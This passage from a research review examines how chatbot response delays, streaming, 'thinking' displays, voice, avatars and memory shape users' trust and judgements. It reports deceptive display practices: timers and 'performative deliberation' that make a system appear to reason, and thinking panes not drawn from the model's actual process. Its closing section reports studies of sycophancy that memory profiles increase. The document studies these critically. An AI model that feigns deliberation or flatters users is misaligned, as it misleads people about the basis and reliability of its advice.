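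That benefit may depend on how familiar people are with chatbots. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a 2022 laboratory experiment in which 202 people used a chatbot to choose a mobile phone plan. The chatbot replied either in under half a second or after an average of 2.3 seconds. Among people who had never used a chatbot, the delay raised social presence, the feeling of human contact, by 0.69 points on a seven-point scale. It lowered social presence by 0.51 points among people who had used one, although the confidence interval for that drop nearly reached zero. Both groups felt about the same social presence with the slower chatbot, but novices felt less than experienced users did with the faster one.

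This result can't be applied directly to Nora's nine-second wait. The "delayed" replies in the phone plan experiment came about as quickly as the fastest replies in Tan and colleagues' study. The participants in that study were all experienced users, and they still gave the 2-second replies lower ratings. By 2026, experienced users may have been used to a different speed.

Age may also affect how users judge delays. In *The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience*, Wang and Lo (2025) had 160 people in Taiwan chat with a GPT-3 companion for five days. Some got instant replies, and others waited a random 10 to 60 seconds for each one. Among people aged 18 to 23, average satisfaction was 4.11 out of 7 with instant replies and 3.29 with delayed ones. Among people aged 56 to 81, the averages were 3.89 and 4.20, respectively.

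Wang and Lo conclude that older adults preferred delayed replies, but their figures suggest only that older participants minded the waiting less than younger participants did. The older group's difference of 0.31 points is small enough to be due to chance, and their intention to use the chatbot again was slightly lower with delays (4.64 rather than 4.73). They may also have had less experience with chatbots, so the study can't separate the effect of age from that of familiarity. The paper also gives conflicting times for the "instant" replies, about 3 seconds in the abstract and 0.1 seconds in the description of the method.

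### What the dots add

A typing indicator can make people more satisfied with a slow chatbot. Kim, Shams and Kim (2025), in *From Seconds to Sentiments*, showed 214 university students a recorded video of a customer booking a hotel room through a chatbot. The chatbot replied instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20 seconds, with or without animated dots. Without the dots, average satisfaction was 5.67 out of 7 for instant replies, 5.62 after 5 seconds and 4.40 after 20. With the dots, it was 5.45 after 20 seconds, but the dots made no significant difference to satisfaction with the shorter waits.

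Kim and colleagues argue that the dots helped by making the chatbot feel more socially present. Their statistical analysis supports this only weakly, because the model they used to predict social presence wasn't itself significant. A simpler explanation could be that students who see nothing happen in a video for 20 seconds may think it has frozen, and moving dots show that it hasn't. If that is why the dots helped, a progress bar would have worked just as well.

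An experiment in virtual reality gives some reason to prefer the social explanation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), people talked to animated characters that took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to answer. During the wait, a character either did nothing, showed a loading icon above its head with a processing sound, or touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Waits above 4 seconds made the experience worse. The gestures and filler words made the characters seem quicker to respond, especially during the longest waits, while the loading icon had no significant effect. If people had only needed to know that the system was still working, the icon should have helped too. The result may not carry over to typing indicators in text chat, because these were spoken conversations with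 characters that had bodies.

More elaborate imitation of human typing can make users like a chatbot less. In a preliminary experiment, *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024) compared an ordinary ChatGPT-based chatbot with one that hesitated while typing and another that both hesitated and corrected itself. Participants liked the self-correcting version best, and some called it thoughtful. They liked the version that only hesitated least, and described it as "dumb" and "robotic". Many found the ordinary version unreal because it typed so fast.

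The self-correcting version changed the wording users saw as well as how it was displayed. The software chose words at random to insert, delete or replace with synonyms, so users could read words that the model had never written. An evaluator who saved only the model's output would have an inaccurate record of what appeared on the screen.

### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

The largest effect of timing comes from a programming fault on compar:IA, a French government website. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. When someone repeated a question that a model had recently answered, the software randomly chose whether to generate a new answer or look for a stored one. New answers streamed onto the screen as the model wrote them. The developers meant stored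 answers to stream too, but the fault made them appear almost at once, in a median of 0.3 seconds compared with 4.3 seconds for new ones.

Chen and colleagues used this fault as a natural experiment. Appearing all at once, rather than streaming, lowered an answer's chance of winning a vote by 25.8 percentage points, excluding ties. To check that the wording wasn't responsible, they found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of the time when they streamed and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters could also attach labels to explain their choice. When a text appeared all at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to label it complete and 7 points more likely to label it incorrect.

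In this case, changing the display affected what people said about an answer's accuracy, even though the words were identical. The labels don't prove that voters believed the answer was false, since they may have picked a reason after choosing. Most of the repeated questions were also short, such as asking for the capital of France. Part of the penalty came from the contrast with an answer still appearing on the other side of the screen. When both answers appeared all at once, each still received fewer thumbs-up ratings than a streamed answer would, but the drop was about half as large.

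This is a problem for model-only evaluation as well as a reason to test interfaces. Developers and researchers use votes like these to rank models, assuming that people are judging the text. A model whose answers the site stored more often would have lost votes even if its answers were no worse. Chen and colleagues point out that a leaderboard meant to rank text should display every answer in the same way. If it is meant to rank the service people use, it also needs to account for the burden of waiting, which a vote between two equally slow answers can't measure.

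The researchers measured the effect of waiting separately. Heavy demand sometimes slowed a model down for everyone, so they could compare faster and slower answers of similar length from the same model. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers were no more likely to win votes. The 95% interval for the effect of doubling the waiting time ran from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. However, doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 points, from 23%. Most of this drop occurred in the slowest fifth of conversations.

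People were also less likely to send another message after a slow reply in ordinary use of ChatGPT, according to WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free public version. Some may have stopped because their question had been answered, so this isn't necessarily bad for them.

These findings don't contradict Tan and colleagues' result for thoughtfulness, because the studies changed different things. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word and kept the speed of the text constant, while heavy demand on compar:IA slowed the whole reply, which typically took 20 seconds to finish. Stored answers removed both the wait and the gradual appearance of the text. A product team would have to test its own timer to learn how it affects users' judgements.

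### Why a wait might change a judgement

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and they make different predictions about Nora.

People may treat time as evidence of effort. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people rated a poem or a painting more highly when told that it had taken longer to make. They also describe experiments with simulated travel websites, in which users valued the results more if they had watched the site list the airlines it was searching. Searching more sites didn't have this effect. The participants in Tan and colleagues' study who took a delay as deliberation seem to have reasoned similarly.

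But signs of effort don't always make people trust a machine more. Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans reported in 2020 that people judged slow predictions from an algorithm to be less accurate and relied on them less, while slowness didn't undermine trust in human predictions. Chen and colleagues explain that people took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but expected prediction to be easy for an algorithm. Seeming to struggle with an easy task makes a machine look less capable. Tan and colleagues cite other research in which people judged slower algorithmic advice to be more accurate. The two findings are compatible if people's response depends on how hard they think the task is for the machine. If so, a nine-second wait might make Nora seem careful when a user asks about a cracked tooth, but broken when they ask about the dentist's opening hours.

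Another explanation is that people expect a chatbot to follow the rules of human conversation, as CASA holds. A reply that arrives before a person could have read the question seems unnatural, and three dots mean that somebody is typing. This fits Gnewuch and colleagues' finding that a chatbot seemed more human when its delays matched the complexity of the messages. If the explanation is right, acceptable waits should also be shorter in speech, where people usually answer each other in under a second. Maslych and colleagues did find that waits above 4 seconds spoiled spoken conversations, whereas waits of 9 seconds did no apparent harm in Tan and colleagues' text chats.

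People's expectations might instead come from other chatbots, as Gambino and colleagues propose. This would explain why novices and experienced users disagreed about instant replies in the phone plan experiment. It could also explain the French votes. Nearly every chatbot answer now streams, so a block of text that appears all at once is unusual. If so, a result from 2018 may already be out of date.

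A wait could also give users time to think, but only 5 of the 140 people who described the delay in Tan and colleagues' experiment said they had used it productively, for example to plan their next question. All five had waited 9 seconds. Other researchers have proposed pauses to reduce overreliance, which would make a delay a safety feature, but the timing of the pause probably matters. Nora's pause comes before the advice appears, so the man with the cracked tooth has nothing to check yet. He could use the 9 seconds to form his own opinion, but he might just watch the typing indicator.

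Streaming may also help by letting people read as the text appears. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with AI writing tools in which people gave the highest quality ratings to text that appeared slightly faster than the average reading speed. To separate this explanation from inferred effort, they suggest showing everyone the same answer, either at a readable pace or mostly in a final burst, and telling half of the readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model has done. If people were inferring effort, the advantage of the readable pace should shrink among those told this. It should remain if the pace makes the text easier to read, or if it prompts an automatic social response of the CASA kind.

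### Timers and real computing time

A reasoning model, which generates intermediate working before it answers, may also take nine seconds. If slower answers from such models are usually better, it is reasonable for users to trust them more. A company that uses a timer to delay Nora's answers gains that trust without improving the answers.

To separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the reasoning, an experimenter can save answers from a fast model and a reasoning model, then show each set with a short wait and with a long one. In a hypothetical example, the fast model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and the reasoning model gets 10 wrong. Users follow 50% of wrong answers after a short wait and 60% after a long one.

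| Wrong answers that users follow, per 100 questions | Short wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 10 | 12 |
| Reasoning model | 5 | 6 |

The reasoning model's better answers prevented five mistakes, but its longer wait added one back. A company that compared its two products as people normally use them would see the number of wrong answers users followed fall from 10 to 6, and might credit the whole drop to the reasoning. If the company put the same long wait on the fast model, users would follow two more wrong answers, and the model's answers would be no better.

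Researchers disagree about whether companies should add delays. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing assistants and research tools might deliberately slow their responses. Chen and colleagues say their results don't support adding delay to make answers seem more thoughtful, because longer waits didn't earn answers more votes and led to fewer follow-up questions. Their objection is more convincing for a commercial chatbot because their data came from people who were free to leave. Their results don't establish whether a delay before the first word would have the same effect.

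Tan and colleagues also recognise that artificial delays can deceive people. They cite a classification of manipulative designs that uses the term "performative deliberation" for hesitation or slow pacing that makes a system appear to reason. They worry that novices will be especially likely to trust slow answers too much, although their own experiment found no significant effect on trust. They propose telling users when a product sets its pace to influence them, or letting users control the pace.

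One experiment suggests that explaining a chatbot's response time can itself affect trust. In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) showed 194 people messages that justified the response time. When the chatbot replied immediately, the explanation made it seem more transparent and raised trust. When the delay depended on the length of the answer, the explanation had no effect, possibly because that delay already made sense to users, while an immediate reply seemed to need justifying. An explanation meant to prevent misplaced trust could therefore increase trust, and an evaluator would need to check whether the answers warranted it.

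### Displays of "thinking"

Many products now fill the wait with text that describes what the model is supposedly thinking. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, had 234 people tell a GPT-4o chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before each reply, one group saw a five-second "thinking" pane that stressed emotional support. Another saw a pane that stressed expertise, with phrases such as "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". A third group saw no pane. The chatbot had the same instructions for generating advice in all three groups. A separate prompt produced the pane's text, so the text didn't record how the model arrived at its advice.

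| Average rating | No pane | Emotional pane | Expertise pane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |

Compared with no pane, the emotional pane significantly raised the ratings for emotional responsiveness and warmth, and the expertise pane raised the rating for understanding and trust. Neither pane significantly changed perceived competence. Only one of the four statements on the understanding and trust scale is about trust; the other three are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions.

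The group without a pane also had no five-second wait, so comparisons with that group can't separate the effect of the text from that of the pause. The two panes lasted equally long, but the emotional one scored about ten points higher on emotional responsiveness, so that difference must come from the text rather than the wait.

Some participants believed what they read in the panes. One person who saw the expertise pane wrote, "It affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources." The only support for that belief was a sentence the researchers had told the model to write. In the emotional group, some people expected more empathetic advice than they received, and the wait irritated one person. A test of the final reply alone would miss both the false reassurance and the disappointment, because the pane isn't part of the reply.

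A product could show the model's actual reasoning instead, but people may find it hard to use. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, as the least interpretable and most demanding to read of four kinds. Companies therefore have a practical reason to show a summary. An evaluator would then have to check whether the summary matches the reasoning and whether it makes people trust the answer more.

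Most of the experiments on delays and displays measured impressions rather than what people did with the advice, but there are exceptions besides the work by Efendić and colleagues. Kim and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which information from a computer was more persuasive after a delay of 5 to 10 seconds than after 0 to 1 or 13 to 18 seconds. Zhou and Hu cite research in which variable response times made people more inclined to follow a chatbot's advice. Neither result shows whether people became worse at rejecting bad advice.

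To test how response delays change users' judgements, researchers need to include answers they know are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) does this in a study of displayed reasoning. Each participant sees eight problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and the AI's answers to four of them are wrong. Some participants see only the answer, while others also see a reasoning trace, a summary of it or an explanation. An experiment on delay could keep the problems and answers, replace the explanations with waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds, and record which answers people accept.

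## How voice and avatars change trust, attachment and use

A timer can delay Nora's answer without changing the words, but a voice mode often changes the words too. The largest trial discussed here compared whole voice modes with text, so it tested how using a voice product affects people. To isolate the effect of the sound, researchers must have a machine read the same words aloud.

### Four weeks of text or voice

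*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Of the 2,539 people enrolled, 981 finished. The researchers assigned each participant to use ChatGPT in text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The nine resulting groups exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

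Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that seems compulsive or unhealthy. In the March 2025 version of the paper, voice users were slightly less emotionally dependent than text users when the analysis held time spent constant (β = −0.07 and −0.11 for the two voices). Voice users were also less lonely. These advantages shrank as people used the chatbot for longer, and at longer daily use the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use.

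A revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to do worse, whichever condition they were assigned. This could be because heavy use harms people, or because people who are already lonely or prone to dependence use a chatbot more.

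A null result in this trial doesn't rule out a small effect. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. The average participant spent only two to three hours with the chatbot over the month, far less than someone who talks to a companion every evening. 61% of those who enrolled didn't finish, which could bias the comparison if different kinds of people dropped out of the voice and text groups. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one made people lonelier than they would have been without it.

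A second randomised trial also found little change in people's social lives. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human did report a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. But the researchers didn't assign people to see it that way, and the people who did had a stronger desire for social connection, which may explain part of the link.

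### The trouble with holding time constant

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, compared with 5.56 and 6.16 minutes with the two voices. Since the researchers assigned the versions at random, the voices probably caused much of the extra use. An analysis that holds time constant therefore leaves out anything the voices did by keeping people talking:

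total effect of voice = effect at a given amount of use + effect of the extra use

Suppose a voice lowers dependence by 0.11 at any given amount of use, but also increases use by 1.8 minutes a day. If each extra minute raises dependence by 0.05, the extra use adds 0.09, and the total effect is a drop of 0.02. A company deciding whether to launch the voice needs to know the total effect, because its customers will decide for themselves how long to talk.

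Holding usage time constant can also make voice appear beneficial when it isn't. In this invented example, half the users are settled and half are prone to dependence. Voice adds three minutes a day to everyone's use but doesn't change anyone's dependence.

| Type of user | Minutes a day with text | Minutes a day with voice | Dependence score with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 3 | 6 | 1 |
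| Prone to dependence | 6 | 9 | 2 |

The average dependence score is 1.5 with both text and voice, which correctly shows no effect. But if an analyst compares only people who spent six minutes a day, the text users are all prone to dependence and the voice users are all settled, so voice seems to lower dependence by one point.

Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, give the general rule that adjusting for something that happens after people receive their assigned version undoes the comparability that randomisation created. Analysts can safely adjust for loneliness at the start of the trial, because the voice couldn't have affected it, but adjusting for minutes of use requires strong assumptions about why some people talk longer than others.

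The findings about long use have the same weakness. People who chose to spend half an hour a day with a neutral voice may have been unusual to begin with. To learn how that much use affects people, researchers would have to assign the time spent as well as the voice.

Voice may still reduce dependence at a given amount of use, as the adjusted results suggest. But the comparison between the groups as the researchers assigned them is better evidence about cause, and it showed no significant difference.

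### What else changes with the voice

Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the voice's sound. The neutral and engaging voices in the trial had different instructions, so the chatbot's words could differ as well as its tone.

The underlying system can differ too. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that ChatGPT has produced speech. Standard Voice Mode transcribed the user's speech, passed the text to a language model and read the reply aloud. Advanced Voice Mode uses a single model that takes in and produces sound. That model could respond to a tremble in the user's voice, which a typed message wouldn't contain.

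A model told to keep spoken replies short can also leave out useful content, such as a warning to see a dentist if a toothache gets worse. A grader could spot that omission in a transcript, provided the test used the voice product's own model and instructions.

Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024, looking for emotional cues such as users seeking support or the chatbot using pet names. Most of these cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But users had chosen their own mode, so the data can't show whether voice caused the difference. People who want company may be more likely to choose voice than people who want help with a spreadsheet.

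The older Standard Voice Mode produced slightly more emotional cues than the newer speech-to-speech system. If richer, more responsive speech were the main cause of these cues, the newer system should have produced more. Phang and colleagues suggest that users may not yet have got used to the newer system.

### The same words read aloud

An experiment that presents the same words as text and as speech removes differences in model, instructions and length. If people judge the spoken answer differently, the cause must be the voice or something else about listening, such as the slower pace.

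*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an experiment with 2,165 American adults. Each person asked a simulated language model 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same answers after the same two-second wait. Half of the conditions showed the answers only as text, and the other half added a synthetic voice that read the text aloud. The researchers also varied whether the answers began with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

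Adding the voice made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate. It didn't significantly change ratings of the system's overall trustworthiness, of the risk of relying on a wrong answer, or of whether people would check the answer elsewhere. Perceived accuracy increased more for health questions than for questions about medication and careers.

The pronoun "I" raised the perceived accuracy of answers about medication and lowered it for answers about careers, but had no overall effect. A transcript would preserve the pronoun but lose the voice, which had the stronger effect here. The comparison is not quite even, because participants heard the voice throughout each answer, while the pronoun appeared once in an opening phrase they may have stopped reading.

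The voice made the system seem more human but did not measurably increase trust. People who saw the system as more human did rate it as more trustworthy, but this may be because some people give generous ratings on both measures rather than because seeming human increases trust.

Age doesn't seem to change the effect much. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two cues with 1,530 American adults aged 18 to 78. The youngest generation gave lower ratings for human likeness, trust and accuracy, but adding speech raised ratings for human likeness and accuracy in every generation.

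These experiments are good evidence that changing only the display can change how accurate the same words seem. They are weaker evidence about whether people rely on the answers, because participants had no personal use for them and only said whether they would check them. Someone asking about their own tablets might behave differently.

*From Delays to Densities* (2024) gave participants uncertain forecasts as speech, text or a chart, then asked them to decide whether to apply salt. They were about as likely to apply it after hearing a forecast as after reading one, but they were more confident in their decisions after hearing it.

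### Humanlike and machine-like voices

A company that gives Nora a voice must also choose how human it should sound. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) studied that choice in *What's the Difference?*, with 81 people and a simulated medical symptom checker. For each of eight short patient descriptions, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A recorded voice then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, and participants chose again.

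The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance and used the same explanations for both voices. The humanlike voice was expressive, with audible breaths and hesitations such as "ähm". The other was flat and slightly slower. Each participant heard one voice for four patients and the other for the remaining four.

Participants rated the humanlike voice as warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy, but no more competent. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the voice disagreed with them and in 1.2% of those where it agreed. The type of voice had no significant effect on how often they changed their diagnosis, how confident they were or how long they took.

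Higher trust ratings with the same decisions are what an evaluator would hope to see if humanlike voices were harmless, but the evidence on decisions is imprecise. The study mainly tested whether disagreement had a larger effect on people's decisions when the voice was humanlike. The estimated ratio between the two effects was 3.66, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 39, so the humanlike voice's effect could be much weaker or far stronger than the other voice's. The interval is so wide because people changed their minds in only 4 of the 324 trials where the voice agreed with them. The result for confidence is more convincing. The two voices' effects differed by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, and the interval excluded differences larger than about a third of a point.

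The experiment also can't measure overreliance. The researchers weren't doctors and didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so a participant who switched might have been following good or bad advice. Participants were also judging invented patients, and might be more or less easily swayed about their own symptoms.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a survey of earlier research on voices, which similarly found that people generally liked humanlike voices more than synthetic ones and often found them more credible. The evidence about persuasion was inconsistent, but they also cite an exception in which the quality of a synthetic voice changed what people chose even though the options stayed the same.

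Another possible harm is that a pleasant voice makes people forget about security. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, published by KU News in October 2026, describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen and his team at the University of Kansas. The team analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, a method that fits a proposed chain of causes to the correlations between survey answers. In the chain that fitted, people who saw their assistant as more human enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and had less intention of giving it up.

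The study's design does not support a claim as strong as the one in the headline. The study did not assign participants a humanlike or a robotic assistant, so the same correlations could arise if people who worry little about security find it easier to enjoy the product and think of it as human. A survey of users is also likely to miss people who stopped using an assistant because they were worried. An experiment could give people the same assistant with different voices and record what they do when it asks for a password or bank details.

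### Adding a face

Some commercial chat products now include animated faces. In July 2025, for example, xAI added animated 3D characters to its Grok app for paying subscribers. An experimenter could isolate the effect of a face by playing the same recorded speech to two groups and showing a moving face to only one. A third group could hear the speech while seeing a still picture of the face, which would separate the effect of the face from the effect of its movement.

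Hamada and Gu have built software that adds an animated face to an existing voice product without altering the product's voice or instructions. The face moves in response to the sound, and the experimenter can also show a still face or none. They haven't yet tested its effect on users. An experiment with live conversations would measure the total effect of the face, including any change in what people say and how the model replies. Hamada and Gu recommend recorded audio for measuring the direct effect.

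Most of the recent experiments with language models use live replies instead, so they can't fully separate the effect of the face from the effect of the words. Their results for trust are mixed. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), participants used a support chatbot either through voice alone or with a virtual human. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust was 7.5 with voice alone and 7.05 with the virtual human. The gap in ratings of effectiveness was larger, at 8.15 and 7.2. The paper reports these as descriptive figures, so they give reason to doubt that a face always helps, but they aren't evidence that it does harm.

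*Believing Anthropomorphism* cites a 2008 experiment in which people trusted a computer more when it had a more humanlike face. But the review by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues found no robust effect of appearance on trust.

A face may also draw attention without improving understanding. *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) compared a text assistant with an avatar, each explaining what data an app would collect, in a virtual reality app store. Some participants found the avatar more engaging and trusted it more, and it often got people interested in the subject. But the paper describes a trade-off between engagement and comprehension, which could be a bad one for privacy policies or medical advice.

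In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025) tested a hospital avatar they had developed. The avatar, a virtual health worker in a Dutch hospital's uniform, answers questions aloud using GPT-4o and the hospital's brochures. The researchers showed 165 people over 40 two videos of it and asked them to imagine being a patient awaiting a hip replacement or the relative of someone with delirium. On a scale from 0 to 6, average trust was 3.92 in the first case and 4.31 in the second. These ratings need a comparison to show whether the avatar changed trust.

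Those scores suggest that people would accept such an avatar, which is a reasonable finding for a feasibility study. They don't show that the face or the uniform raised trust, because nobody rated the same answers without them, and participants might have given plain text from their hospital a 5.

Evidence about behaviour is also mixed, but one large experiment found a clear effect. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) assigned 576 Americans to one of four talking avatars, a text chatbot or no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. Participants chose between pairs of products on a screen before and after talking to the AI about sustainability for at least five minutes.

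People who talked to any of the avatars shifted further towards sustainable products than people who used the text chatbot (β between 0.40 and 0.60). The avatars' effects didn't differ significantly from one another. The avatar of an unnamed woman had a larger effect than the chatbot, and this comparison is the closest test of the interface because both had neutral identities, similar instructions and the same environmental facts.

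The experiment shows that a whole interface can change choices, but not which part of it did so. The result can't be attributed to the woman's face, because participants also spoke to the avatar and heard a synthetic voice, while chatbot users typed and read. The model also wrote its replies during the conversation, so a spoken session may have covered different arguments from a typed one. Nobody paid for the products, so the choices may have been easier to shift than real purchases.

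The later results are less certain. Only half of the original participants, 287 people, returned about two months later. Of the avatar groups, only those who had talked to the whale still chose significantly more sustainable products than people who had no conversation, and the whale wasn't significantly more effective than the other avatars.

Other experiments found that voice and avatars had little or no effect on behaviour. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an immersive study in which a visible character increased people's sense of presence but didn't reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks. They also cite Future You, a chatbot that plays the user's older self, which had similar effects in text, voice and avatar versions. They note that reviews of the field don't find that a visible body helps across all tasks.

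Physical bodies haven't produced a consistent effect either. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025), a small experiment, participants talked to a robot or a chatbot and then said how many hours they would volunteer. Across the two tones tested, average empathy scores were 25.3 and 25.7 for the robot and 24.1 and 24.8 for the chatbot. Most people offered two to four hours whichever they had talked to.

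The sustainability experiment used only good causes, so it doesn't show how readily people would take bad advice from an avatar. A test of overreliance would have the unnamed woman recommend the wrong product to some participants, give others the same recommendation in text, and compare how many in each group followed it.

### When looks promise more than the system delivers

A face can lower trust by raising expectations. Xiao and colleagues explain that people use a system's appearance to judge what it can do. If Nora looks like a person, users may expect it to follow a joke, notice that they are upset and remember what they said a minute ago. When its replies fall short, users can become uncomfortable or reject the system. The same replies in a plain text box would disappoint them less because they would have expected less.

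This differs from the uncanny valley, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 idea that a robot that looks almost human can be unsettling. That discomfort comes from the robot's appearance, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily remove it. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn made their avatars slightly cartoonish to avoid this effect, but they didn't measure whether users found them uncanny.

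The virtual human in the peer-support study may have got lower ratings than the voice alone because its face raised expectations that the model didn't meet, though stiff animation could have had the same effect. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by pairing the same face with a weak model and a strong one. If unmet expectations are the problem, the face should lower ratings more with the weak model, whereas stiff animation should lower them with both.

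Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) describes a study in Singapore in which 140 people aged 60 to 89 talked to Ami Chat, a chatbot with a cartoon avatar of a Singaporean woman. Those who saw it as more human were less inclined to use it, while those who found its responses genuine were more inclined to. Since everyone talked to the same avatar, the study only compares people's impressions of it and can't show that a less human avatar would attract more users.

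Unmet expectations could keep users from trusting a poor system too much, but only when users can see its faults. People notice when an avatar interrupts them or answers the wrong question. But a man with a cracked tooth who is wrongly advised to wait two weeks can't tell that the advice is wrong, so it won't disappoint him until later.

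## How memory changes both the model and the user

Many chat products now remember what users told them in earlier conversations. Unlike a face or a timer in the interface, memory can affect both the model and the user, so an experiment that only switches it on or off can't show which effect changed the user's decision.

### How a product remembers

Products usually remember things about a user without changing the model's weights. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe the typical process, which might go like this for Nora:

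1. In March, the man mentions that he is frightened of dentists. The product's software extracts a short note from the conversation, such as "User is afraid of dentists".
2. The software stores the note in a memory bank outside the model.
3. In July, he asks about his tooth, and the software searches the bank for notes related to the question.
4. The software inserts those notes into the model's input, next to the question.
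5. The model replies to the whole input, and may or may not mention the note.

In symbols:

notes = Extract(past conversations)

reply = Model(question, Retrieve(question, notes))

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that system prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggested that these products usually added a fixed set of memories to each new conversation instead of searching for them.

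The stored notes can also change between conversations. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that combines information from many chats and revises it as time passes. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Users had asked ChatGPT to save only 4.1% of the 2,050 memory entries that *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined from 65 people who had donated their chat histories.

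Users can learn that they were remembered from the interface or from the reply itself. A "Memory updated" notice and a button for saving a fact are display-only cues if the model never receives them. If Nora writes "I know dentists worry you", the reminder is part of the reply, so a transcript preserves it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for underwater flash photography, and ChatGPT begins by naming the camera, housing and flashes the user already owns. Naming them makes the answer more useful and also shows the user that ChatGPT remembered them.

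Users may not see everything the model receives. ChatGPT can list "Sources" under a personalised reply, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the reply. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often without deleting the chat it came from. Deleting a chat may leave behind a separate memory that ChatGPT saved from it. A user could therefore think that information has been deleted when it is still stored.

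### What stored memories do to the reply

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* used real conversations to test how memory affects advice. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot their everyday questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models about ten personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

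| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the full conversation (points) | Change with the memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the long conversation it came from. The researchers suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalise mattered more than the facts in the profile. Some of the increase may have nothing to do with the user, because adding unrelated, computer-generated conversations also made three of the models more sycophantic, by 5 to 15 points. GPT 5.1's results suggest that memory doesn't inevitably make a model more sycophantic. The researchers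 built the profiles with their own simple method because companies don't offer their apps' memory features through the API.

A summary can also leave out the part of a conversation that corrected the user. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked models a related question. The model received no earlier conversation, the full conversation, or notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer:

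sycophancy = P(user's wrong answer | correct answer without context)

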